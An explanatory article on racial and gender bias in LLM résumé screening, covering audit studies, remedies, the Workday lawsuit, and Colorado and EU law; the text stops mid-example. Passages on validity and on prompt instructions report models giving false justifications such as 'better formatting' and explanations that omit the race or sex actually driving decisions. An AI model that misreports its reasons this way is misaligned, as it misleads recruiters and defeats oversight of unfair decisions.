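In a 2004 experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Each résumé had a name common among either white or Black Americans. Employers called back about 9.7% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.5% of those with Black-sounding names.

Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) puts the advantage of white-coded names in that experiment at 1.6 percentage points, comparing applications for the same kind of job at the same employer. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 2.1 points, apparently without limiting the comparison in this way.

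Models are easier to test for bias than employers. An employer who received two copies of one résumé under different names would notice, but a model can rate each copy without access to the other, so researchers can change only the name and repeat the comparison thousands of times.

### Fourteen models, 24,024 pairs each

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models from eight developers. For each of 6,006 advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, they wrote four pairs of candidates, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and only their names differed. The researchers showed each model one candidate at a time and instructed it to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. A second test compared 48,048 pairs of male and female names.

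In the table, a positive gap means the model favoured white-coded or male names. An asterisk marks a gap that is not statistically significant.

| Model | Released | "Yes" answers in the race test | White minus Black, in points | Men minus women, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 78% | −0.14* | +0.11* |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 52% | −0.16* | −0.53 |
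| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | 13% | −0.16* | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03* |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2025 | 58% | −0.40 | no result |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
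| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |

(The paper dates Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic released it a year later.)

The only model from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, had the same kind of bias as the employers, and to a similar degree. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white-coded names. Seven clearly favoured Black-coded names, by up to 3.01 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast also favoured Black-coded names, but their gaps were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four had no significant gap.

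GPT-3.5-turbo was also the only model that significantly favoured men. Ten of the 12 later models with results favoured women. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap in either test, accepting about 22% of the men and 28% of the women. That is an impact ratio of 0.79 for men, just under the four-fifths benchmark.

GPT-3.5-turbo would easily pass the same benchmark, because it accepted about 92% of white-coded candidates and 90% of Black-coded ones. Its bias looks more serious when measured by rejection rates, which were about 10% for Black-coded candidates and 8% for white-coded ones. A Black-coded name therefore raised the risk of rejection by roughly a quarter.

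### Counting the pairs that split

When a model accepts or rejects both candidates in a pair, the result is not evidence that it favors either name. Gao and colleagues therefore based their significance test on discordant pairs, in which the model accepted one candidate and rejected the other. GPT-3.5-turbo produced 1,396 discordant pairs, accepting only the white-coded candidate in 953 and only the Black-coded candidate in 443. The difference of 510, divided by all 24,024 pairs, gives the gap of 2.12 percentage points.

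If the model had no preference, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss, and about 698 would go each way. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one. With *b* for the larger count and *c* for the smaller:

χ² = (*b* − *c* − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = (953 − 443 − 1)² / 1,396 = 186

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, and a value of 186 practically never.

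GPT-oss-120b split twice as many pairs, 2,803 in all, but almost evenly: 1,382 favored the white-coded candidate and 1,421 the Black-coded one. The test shows no sign of a preference for either race (p ≈ 0.5). Still, in almost 12% of pairs the model rejected one candidate and gave the other an interview. Some of these differences may be random, because a model can give different answers to an identical request even at settings that should prevent it.

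### Limits of the comparison

The evidence for a change between generations is weaker than it would seem from the number of pairs, because one model from 2023 cannot represent every model of that year. Gao and colleagues think the likely cause is post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model how to behave. They think it first pushed models past neutrality and then back towards it. This is plausible, but they did not compare any model before and after post-training.

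As further evidence, they say that models that favour Black-coded names tend to favour women too. This pattern depends on one model, GPT-3.5-turbo. The correlation between the race and sex gaps is about 0.3 across all 13 models with both results, and close to zero without it. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest race gap and only a moderate sex gap, while Claude 3 Haiku had the largest sex gap and no significant race gap.

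The researchers switched off hidden reasoning in OpenAI's newer GPT-5 models, though an employer might leave it on. The models saw only the employer, job title, location and date of each advertisement, with no list of requirements. GPT-oss-120b accepted 13% of candidates in the race test but 45% in the sex test, although the instructions and advertisements were the same. The paper does not explain this difference.

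Names can also signal social class. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) cites research showing that people associate a name less strongly with a race if it is common among highly educated mothers of that race. A model that reacts to a Black-coded name may therefore be reacting partly to the social class the name suggests. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) checked the names used in its own test and found that perceived social class did track race.

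### Why other studies disagree

Earlier studies found different patterns of bias. Webster cites a 2024 study in which embedding models preferred white-associated names in 85% of tests. These models turn documents into lists of numbers and compare them instead of answering questions. Keita and colleagues cite a test on about 361,000 résumés in which a GPT model gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men. The table above would not show a penalty specific to Black men, because it reports race and sex separately.

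The question the model is asked also matters. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two sexes and six ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model gave men a higher average estimate, whether prompted as an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert, with gaps of 0.98% to 2.82%. As an ordinary recruiter, GPT-4o-mini estimated salaries $899 higher for men, but it favoured women by 1.85 points when asked to choose whom to interview.

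The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the salary test also gave men and women different descriptions, such as "technical" for a man and "understanding" for a woman. When the researchers used identical descriptions on 300 résumés, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the ordinary recruiter's estimate in three of four models, but raised the senior expert's in only one. A salary estimate can also be read as a forecast of pay. Since men earn more than women on average, a model that estimates higher salaries for men could be accurate by that standard and still harm a woman whose employer uses the estimate to set her pay.

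Other differences come from the form of answer a model is asked to give. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 résumés using six forms of judgment, including pass or fail, a score, and a choice between two candidates. The models showed little or no bias based on names, including Indian surnames associated with caste. But when they compared two résumés, the order of the résumés significantly affected their choice.

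Suppose a model picks the first of two equally qualified candidates 60% of the time, whatever their names. An auditor who always puts the white candidate first will find a 60–40 preference for white candidates, and one who reverses the order in half the pairs will find none.

Forcing a model to choose between tied candidates can exaggerate a small preference. A model might consider two candidates equal but always choose the woman if it has to pick one. A test that forces a choice would show a 100–0 preference for women, while one that lets the model accept both would show no preference. Roy and colleagues cite an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage in which ties and order preferences had effects as large as the demographic ones.

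Details that seem unrelated to race can also change the result. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no gap when they instructed models to avoid bias. When they added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 points appeared. These gaps favoured Black and female candidates in every model and setting where a bias emerged. The researchers suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's description of its culture caused the gaps, but removing them made little difference.

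### Summaries, agents and random noise

A recruiter may read a model's summary of a candidate instead of the résumé, so biased wording could matter even if the model makes no decision. In the study by Keita and colleagues, models used more words about warmth and fewer about drive and competence when explaining their view of a woman. Much of this difference came from descriptions the researchers had written into the résumés, and it shrank sharply when they excluded those words. Repeating such descriptions can still do harm, because people often describe women this way in letters of recommendation, and the model passes that language on to the recruiter.

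Companies also increasingly use agents, which are models that carry out a task in several steps, and a bias in an early step could grow in later ones. Morla and colleagues tried to measure this by asking models to reason first, to stage a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or to request more information. Each version was a single request to the model, and the models never received the information they requested, so the test provides little evidence about agents that search, contact candidates and act on what they learn.

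Their results are more useful as a warning about noise. In hiring, white male names received the lowest scores wherever there was a consistent difference, but the effect was only 0.16 to 0.31 times the standard deviation of the scores a model gave to repeated, identical requests. Sending the same résumé twice could easily change its score more than changing the name would.

The researchers nearly reported a much larger bias. In an earlier draft, they compared the spread between the highest and lowest of six groups with the difference between two identical runs, found that the spread was 2.4 times as large, and took this as evidence of substantial disparity. But six random numbers cover a wider range, on average, than two. For scores that follow a bell curve, the expected range is 2.53 standard deviations for six numbers and 1.13 for two, a ratio of 2.25, so chance accounted for nearly all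 of the apparent bias.

Using many measures at once also makes false alarms more likely, as it did in Amsterdam. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) applied nine measures to a résumé-ranking system. Changes in score and in who made the shortlist stayed within their limits, but two other measures gave borderline warnings, including one about the neutral version of the résumés. The researchers, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, take this as a reason to use several measures.

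### Can the models recognise a better candidate?

A tool that gave every résumé a score of 70 would pass any paired test of fairness, but it would not be valid. A valid screener chooses the better-qualified candidate and ignores details irrelevant to the job. Validity is hard to measure with real applicants because nobody knows for certain which of them would have done the job better.

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, avoided this problem by creating pairs of résumés in which they knew which one was stronger. They collected 186 job descriptions and had language models write a résumé that met the requirements of each. They then made a weaker version by removing one to three required qualifications, and a stronger one by adding one to three preferred qualifications. The screener could pick either résumé or decline to choose. The table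 shows how often five of the nine models picked the stronger one, with ranges showing how the results varied between the two models that wrote the résumés.

| Model | One qualification apart | Three qualifications apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

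Over 90% of the failures by GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B were refusals to choose, which a recruiter could settle by reading both résumés, so their low figures are less alarming than they look. Llama 3.1 8B, which had the largest race gap of the 14 models tested, picked the weaker candidate in about two-thirds of its failures. Newer and larger models did better, but all the figures are probably optimistic, because the models picked the stronger candidate an average of 9 percentage points less often when the researchers used real résumés posted on Reddit.

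The researchers also gave the models pairs of equally qualified candidates with different names or affiliations. For a software engineering job, Llama 3.1 8B declined to choose in only 18% of these pairs, compared with 98% for GPT-5. Some models justified an arbitrary choice with false reasons, such as "better formatting" when both résumés had much the same format. When made to choose, the models selected white men least often overall, though this pattern weakened or reversed for a job that required German.

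Validity and fairness did not always go together. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at finding the stronger candidate but selected equally qualified groups at different rates, while GPT-5 selected them at nearly the same rate.

Webster looked for tools that seem fair because they cannot tell candidates apart, a problem Webster calls the "Illusion of Neutrality". The study tested the free versions of eight chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. Each chatbot scored résumés that were identical except for the name, and was then tested on résumés that did not suit the job or that used misleading keywords. Several chatbots that had seemed relatively unbiased failed to distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience.

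All the models still scored a strong finance candidate higher than a badly underqualified candidate for a different job, so their scores were not random. But the faster and slower versions of Gemini differed by nearly 30 points out of 100 on the same underqualified résumé, so an employer who tested one version for bias would learn little about the other.

These results make a finding of no bias harder to interpret. GPT-5.4-mini had no significant race or sex gap in the 14-model test, but it accepted about four in five candidates, and the test did not check whether it rejected the right ones. A bias audit should therefore include some candidates who clearly should be accepted and others who clearly should be rejected.

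### Removing names

The simplest remedy is to delete names before the model reads a résumé. This removes the detail that most paired tests change, but other details can still reveal a candidate's race or sex. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool after it learned to mark down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

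Karvonen and Marks tested whether language models have the same weakness. They took résumés without names and added membership of an alumni network, either from Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, or from Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. A college also suggests prestige and region, so race may not explain the whole difference. But the gap shrank when the researchers suppressed information about race inside the models, which suggests that the models were inferring race from the college.

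An employer could delete the colleges from résumés too, but they may be relevant to the job. Removing every trace of race from Impact Pro's data would similarly have meant removing much of the medical record.

### Telling the model to be fair

An instruction to avoid bias takes almost no effort to add, and early studies found that it worked. Karvonen and Marks tried four, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles. In simple tests, the four open models they examined had gaps of less than 2 points. When the researchers added information about Meta and kept the instructions the same, the gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates.

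Commercial models were no more reliable. With Meta's information added, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the researchers told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer could therefore test a prompt, find no bias, and then introduce bias by making the job sound more selective.

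Reading a model's explanations is a poor way to catch this bias. The researchers examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when they changed the candidate's race or sex. None of its explanations mentioned race or sex. A recruiter who checked the decisions one at a time would have found a plausible case for each, and would have had to compare both versions of a résumé to see the problem.

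### Editing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks also tried to stop models from using race and sex at all. As a language model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers compared the average activations for text about Black people with those for text about white people, and did the same for men and women. The difference between each pair of averages gives a direction, a combination of numbers that tends to change with race or sex.

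They then set every activation to a neutral point along each direction. If **v** is the original activation, **u** is the direction (scaled to length one) and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along it, the edited activation is:

**v′** = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*)**u**

The term **v** · **u** measures how far the activation lies along the direction. Suppose text about white candidates averages 3 on this measure and text about Black candidates averages 1. The midpoint is 2, so the edit moves every activation to 2 along that direction and leaves its other components unchanged. The researchers applied the edit at every layer and to every piece of text.

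This was the only one of the three remedies that worked consistently in the researchers' realistic tests. It always reduced the gap to less than 2.5 points, and usually to less than 1. It also worked on the college test, although the researchers had found the directions using separate, artificial examples in which names or explicit descriptions indicated race. Earlier, other researchers had used a related method to roughly halve racial bias in two models, but their version did not transfer well between prompts.

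The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points for three models and by 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. It changed the share of candidates each model accepted in previously unbiased settings by at most 1.8 points. Neither result shows whether an edited model is still as good at picking the stronger candidate, which is what an employer would most want to know.

The method also requires access to a model's internal workings, so an employer that rents a commercial model cannot apply it without the developer's help. The tests compared only Black with white candidates and men with women, and generally did not include detailed job descriptions. Even a perfect edit would only make the model ignore race and gender, so it would not correct a job requirement that excludes one group more than another for no good reason.

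### The Workday lawsuit

An American court is considering whether Workday, the maker of a widely used hiring platform, can be liable for discrimination. Derek Mobley, who is over 40, sued the company in 2023. He applied for more than 100 jobs through its software and got none of them, according to Lada, Neal and colleagues (2025) in *Federal Court Allows Collective Action Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Hiring Bias*. The plaintiffs claim that the tools rely on biased training data or copy employers' past discrimination, according to the law firm DWT (2025). The proposed class actions cover race, sex, age and disability.

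Workday denies the claims. A spokesperson quoted in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* said that the company's tools assess only qualifications and ignore protected attributes such as race, age and disability. Even if that is true, the college experiment shows why the tools could still be biased. The company also says that its customers control their own hiring. That may limit its legal responsibility, but the tools may still influence customers' decisions. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased recommendations from a language model changed the decisions of the people reviewing them.

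In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective action, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 the judge let claims under California law proceed, as Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to reject the proposed classes and break up the age collective. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company says that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined, and that each employer decides whether to switch the features on and how to set them up. It adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and nearly 500 that did not.

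That comparison weakens any argument that a rejection alone shows the software was at fault. But it does not show that the two sets of employers rejected older or Black applicants at the same rate. The experiments on chatbots cannot show this either, because Workday's features came from two companies that trained them on different data. A paired test of those features, using the settings of the employers involved, would be more informative. The judge will hear both of Workday's requests on March 9, 2027.

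## Colorado and the European Union: whether the law should require attention to group differences

The applicants suing Workday are trying to prove discrimination after it allegedly happened. In May 2024 Colorado passed a law that would have made companies look for it in advance. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law, arguing that a duty to prevent unequal outcomes pushes developers to discriminate. The state repealed the law before it took effect. Since July 2026 the European Union has made it easier to look for group differences by letting companies process data on traits such as race and religion when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

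### Colorado's 2024 Act

The Colorado AI Act covered systems that were a substantial factor in important decisions about people, such as decisions about jobs, loans, housing and health care. Developers and the companies using their systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". The Act defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of a protected attribute, so it covered unintended effects as well as deliberate ones.

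The law would have required a company using such a system to complete an impact assessment at least once a year. The company would have had to describe the system's purpose, data and known limitations, analyse the risk of algorithmic discrimination and explain what it had done about that risk. The assessment is similar to the card for the imaginary cost model, except that it would have been mandatory. A developer would also have had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general after learning that its system had probably caused discrimination. Each violation could have cost $20,000.

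The Act exempted systems used solely for self-testing or solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants in order "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act with reservations, objecting that discrimination laws generally focus on intentional conduct, whereas this one regulated results. His description of discrimination law is only partly true, because American employment law has covered unintended disparate impact since a Supreme Court decision in 1971. The legislature later postponed the Act's effective date from February to June 2026.

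### The lawsuit and the replacement

xAI sued on April 9, 2026. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes Grok as answering only to evidence and reason, and accuses Colorado of forcing developers to promote its views on racial justice. The company argued that the Act violated its freedom of speech, burdened trade between states, was too vague and denied people the equal protection of the laws. On April 24 the Justice Department (2026) joined the case on xAI's side, objecting both to the duty to prevent unintentional disparate impact and to the exemption for diversity.

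Three days later a magistrate judge approved a pause in enforcement that all sides had accepted. On May 14 Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| | 2024 Act (never took effect) | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Duty of reasonable care | No new duty |
| Looking for group differences | Impact assessment every year | Not required |
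| What developers tell their customers | Intended uses, data, limitations, and how they tested for and reduced discrimination | Intended uses, types of training data, known limitations and risks |
| What a rejected person gets | Reasons, correction of data, appeal to a human | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, human review if "commercially reasonable" |
| Exemption for diversity efforts | Yes | None |

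Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes the removal of the "burdensome" risk assessments as one of the main changes. Businesses had complained about the cost of complying, and an annual assessment can become a formality.

But the rights that remain belong to individuals, and an individual usually cannot see a group difference. Suppose the hiring company that used postcodes rejects an applicant from the south of the city. Under the new law, the applicant would learn that software played a part, could correct a wrong address and could ask a trained person to review the decision. The address is right, however, and the law does not require anyone to correct a prediction or a score. The reviewer would consider one application and have no reason to notice that one racial group got 52 interviews and the other 32. Hospitals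 are exempt from most of the law except when they act as employers, so patients ranked too low by a cost model would have even less protection.

### What still applies in Colorado

The new law leaves existing discrimination law in place. A rejected applicant can still sue under the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, and neither using software nor complying with the new law is a defence. If the software's developer and the employer were both at fault, the court divides responsibility between them. They cannot use a contract to shift liability for their own discrimination onto each other. Federal laws on employment, housing, credit and disability still apply. Insurers come under a separate Colorado law on unfair discrimination by algorithms.

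xAI cited many of these laws in its complaint as evidence that the 2024 Act was unnecessary. They do prohibit much of the same conduct, but they mostly operate after someone has been harmed and suspects why. The repealed duty would have made a company check before anyone complained.

It is also unclear when Colorado will be able to enforce the new law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* reproduces the judge's order, which also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session. Under the order, the attorney general cannot pursue violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction or within 14 days after the ruling. xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to make that request, and the court's docket listed no such request as of November 16. Companies will therefore probably have duties in January 2027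 that the state cannot yet enforce.

The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* sets out the timetable for those rules, which the office must adopt before January 1. The office published a draft in August and a revised one in October. With the revised draft, it promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected that such a promise would not bind the office and asked for at least another year. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the law's first fiscal year, assuming it would take two-fifths of one employee's time.

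The replacement law removed both the duty and the exemption that xAI had targeted in its equal-protection claim, leaving that claim with little to challenge. The political dispute has continued, however. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July that a federal proposal against state AI laws specifically mentioned the Colorado Act, two months after its repeal.

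### The case for blindness

The challengers' argument is stronger than the talk of "woke" ideology in the Justice Department's press release suggests. It starts from the fact that groups differ in almost every record a model might learn from, so almost any useful model will produce a gap on some measure. The results on court risk scores show that when base rates differ between groups, an imperfect model cannot remove every gap at once.

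A developer under the 2024 Act could not know in advance which gaps between groups a court would excuse. The Act counted only "unlawful" impact, but whether an impact is unlawful often depends on whether the company can justify it, and courts decide that case by case. A cautious company might therefore try to eliminate every gap. The federal government predicted in its complaint, quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, that "demographic calibration" would become the standard for compliance.

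The easiest way to close a gap between groups is often to treat their members differently. In Broward County, for example, equal false positive rates would have required separate detention thresholds for each group. A person who loses from such an adjustment has done nothing to deserve it and may never have benefited from past discrimination.

The Supreme Court dealt with a similar case in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters a promotion exam, and white candidates did much better than Black ones. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. Firefighters who had passed sued, and the Court ruled that New Haven had discriminated against them by race, because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit.

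xAI warned that developers might "overcorrect" in the same way. The tests of language models on résumés make this plausible, since several recent models favoured Black and female candidates. But those models reached the market without Colorado's law, so they cannot show what the law would have caused. Companies never had to comply with the Act, so nobody knows whether they would have responded with quotas, better tests or paperwork.

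xAI's argument about the diversity exemption is weaker. The company said that a developer could escape liability by building a system solely to increase diversity. The exemption covered expanding a pool, which most naturally means advertising a job more widely or inviting more people to apply, and doing so need not affect who gets the job. But the Act did not define "diversity" or "historical discrimination", and the legislature could have avoided much of the dispute by stating that the exemption did not cover the final selection.

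### Measuring, choosing and adjusting

Defenders of laws like Colorado's reply that paying attention to group differences can mean three things. A company can measure outcomes by group, choose between models partly by their effects on groups, or adjust individual decisions according to a person's group. Arguments against the third do not automatically apply to the first two.

Measuring group differences does not change anyone's score. New York City's audit rule requires employers to publish selection rates but sets no minimum. The main objection to measuring, that a company with a bad figure will feel pressure to improve it by any means available, is a reason to restrict those means. A company that doesn't measure will not know whether its model has the same fault as Impact Pro, the hospital software that ranked Black patients too low.

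Developers can often build several models that perform equally well and choose among them. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 50 in each group would do it well. One model relies mainly on applicants' work history and another mainly on a short work sample. Neither uses race, and each applies a single cut-off to all applicants.

| | Work-history model | Work-sample model |
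|---|---|---|
| Invited from group A | 60 | 50 |
| Invited from group B | 30 | 40 |
| Good candidates invited from group A | 45 | 39 |
| Good candidates invited from group B | 25 | 31 |
| All good candidates invited | 70 of 90 | 70 of 90 |
| Correct decisions | 150 of 200 | 150 of 200 |
| Impact ratio for group B | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The company interviews the same number of people with either model, and the same number of them would do the job well, but the models miss different good candidates. Perhaps more of group B's good candidates have gaps in their work history, from caring for relatives or from losing jobs when a factory closed. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have no reason to prefer either model and might use the work-history model because its data were already on file.

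The hospital study is a real case that comes close. Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the top-ranked patients while capturing almost as much avoidable cost. Federal employment law also recognises the idea. Even if an employer shows that a practice is necessary for the job, a plaintiff can win a disparate-impact case by identifying an alternative that serves the employer as well, has less effect on the group, and that the employer refuses to adopt.

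However, six good candidates from group A miss out on interviews under the work-sample model that they would have got under the work-history model. If the company chose the model because of race, a critic can say that it rejected them because of race. A Virginia case raised this issue after Thomas Jefferson High School, a selective public school, dropped its entrance exam and reserved places for the best students from each middle school. The people choosing students did not know their race, but parents argued that officials had designed the policy to reduce the number of Asian American students, whose share of offers fell from 73% to 54%. An appeals court upheld the policy in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, with two justices dissenting.

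In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court said that before anyone takes a test, an employer may consider how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity. New Haven had taken away results that particular people had already earned. By that reasoning, a company that compares models before using one is in a stronger legal position than a company that replaces a model because of who it selected. Courts have not settled how far this reasoning protects developers who choose a model because of its effect on a racial group.

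If a developer builds 500 models and picks the one with the smallest gap between groups, the gap will be small partly by luck. It may be larger among new applicants, much as Amsterdam's results changed between the tests and the pilot. The developer should therefore test the chosen model on records that were not used to choose it. If the fairer model is slightly less accurate, somebody also has to decide how much accuracy to give up.

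Adjusting decisions is different because it makes a person's group part of the decision. Suppose the company keeps the work-history model but adds points to everyone in group B until 40 of them get interviews. An applicant from group A could then lose an interview to someone with a lower original score, purely because of race. The federal Civil Rights Act of 1991 already forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, religion, sex or national origin.

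Some methods fall between choosing and adjusting. Amsterdam's reweighting used nationality in training but not as an input, so two applicants with the same inputs got the same score. But group information still shaped the rule the model learned, and a court could regard that as either a better way of building one model or a hidden preference.

A law could require companies to measure outcomes and look for equally good alternatives while forbidding them to adjust individual scores by race or sex. The 2024 Act left companies to work out what "reasonable care" allowed. This was a weakness, but the legislature could have fixed it without dropping the duty to look for discrimination.

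### The federal order against disparate impact

The federal government has turned against disparate impact more broadly. In April 2025 President Donald Trump issued an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, directing federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. Its rationale, much like the challengers' in Colorado, was that fear of liability for unequal results all but requires employers to consider race. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then decided to close the disparate-impact complaints it was still investigating. A separate order, on the neutrality of chatbots, applies to government purchases.

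An executive order cannot repeal a law passed by Congress, so Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against job discrimination, still prohibits unjustified disparate impact. Workers can sue over it, as the applicants in the Workday case are doing, and states can enforce their own laws. But suing without the government's help is expensive, because a rejected applicant needs records about thousands of other people to prove a pattern.

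### Europe's Article 4a

EU data protection law makes it harder for European companies to measure outcomes by race. It generally prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but employers and welfare offices have difficulty relying on consent. Sex, age and nationality are not special categories, which is one reason Amsterdam could test its welfare model more easily by nationality than by ethnicity.

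The EU's AI Act originally made an exception for developers of high-risk systems, allowing them to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. Article 4a replaces that exception. It extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, covers other AI systems and models. The European Commission had proposed allowing the processing when "necessary", but the final text requires it to be strictly necessary.

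The safeguards are detailed:

- An organisation must first establish that it cannot detect and correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
- It must restrict reuse of the sensitive data and protect them with strong security measures, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people may have access, and the organisation must document that access.
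- It may not pass the data to other parties.
- It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records must explain why the processing was strictly necessary.

Suppose a Dutch bank finds that it refuses loans unusually often to applicants from certain postcodes, and suspects that its model disadvantages people of Moroccan descent. The bank could use synthetic data to test whether the model is sensitive to postcodes, but this would not reveal how real applicants of Moroccan descent had fared. It would have a good argument for collecting ethnicity from a sample of applicants and keeping it from the staff who decide on loans, but a much weaker one for permanently recording every customer's ethnicity in case it proved useful.

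Privacy advocates have good reasons to be wary even of the sample. A database of people's religion or ethnicity can leak, and a later government can demand it for another purpose. In the occupied Netherlands, the Nazis used population registers that recorded religion to find Jews. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities accepted the aim of Article 4a but wanted the strict test restored and the permission limited to cases where bias could do serious harm.

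The safeguards also have drawbacks. A bank that deletes the data after correcting its model cannot use them to check whether the bias has come back, and may have to ask people for the data again. The ban on passing data to others makes it harder for an outside auditor to verify the bank's figures. These drawbacks seem acceptable for data this sensitive, provided the bank keeps the totals for each group and a record of how it calculated them.

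Article 4a allows organisations to look for bias but does not require them to. That requirement comes from the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, under which developers must examine their data for likely biases and take steps to prevent them. The EU had planned to apply these rules from August 2026 but has postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and welfare, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys and lifts. Until then, developers can generally choose not to test their models for bias under the AI Act, although the EU's laws against indirect discrimination, its equivalent of disparate impact, still apply.

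### Estimating group membership from names and addresses

In the United States, federal rules generally forbid lenders to ask applicants their race, except for mortgages, so auditors often have to estimate it. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines the racial mix of people with the applicant's surname and the racial mix of the area where the applicant lives. Auditors use this information to check for discrimination, while the admissions program at St George's used similar information, surname and place of birth, to mark applicants down.

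With two groups, the probability that a person belongs to group B is:

P(B | surname, area) = P(B | surname) × P(area | B) / [P(B | surname) × P(area | B) + P(A | surname) × P(area | A)]

Suppose half of the people with a certain surname belong to group A and half to group B. A person with that surname lives in an area that is home to 0.03% of the country's group B and 0.01% of its group A. The surname alone gives even odds that the person belongs to group B, and the area multiplies those odds by three, so the probability is 75%. The formula assumes that within each group, a person's surname is unrelated to where they live.

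The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, used this method in a 2013 case against Ally, a car lender. It alleged that Ally's pricing policy had led minority borrowers to pay more, and Ally agreed to pay $98 million. Lenders complained that the method misidentified many borrowers and exaggerated the gap. In a 2023 draft rule on testing life insurers' models, Colorado's insurance regulator proposed a version of the method that also uses first names.

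Errors in the estimate can shrink or widen the measured gap. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each group and approves 60% of group A's and 40% of group B's.

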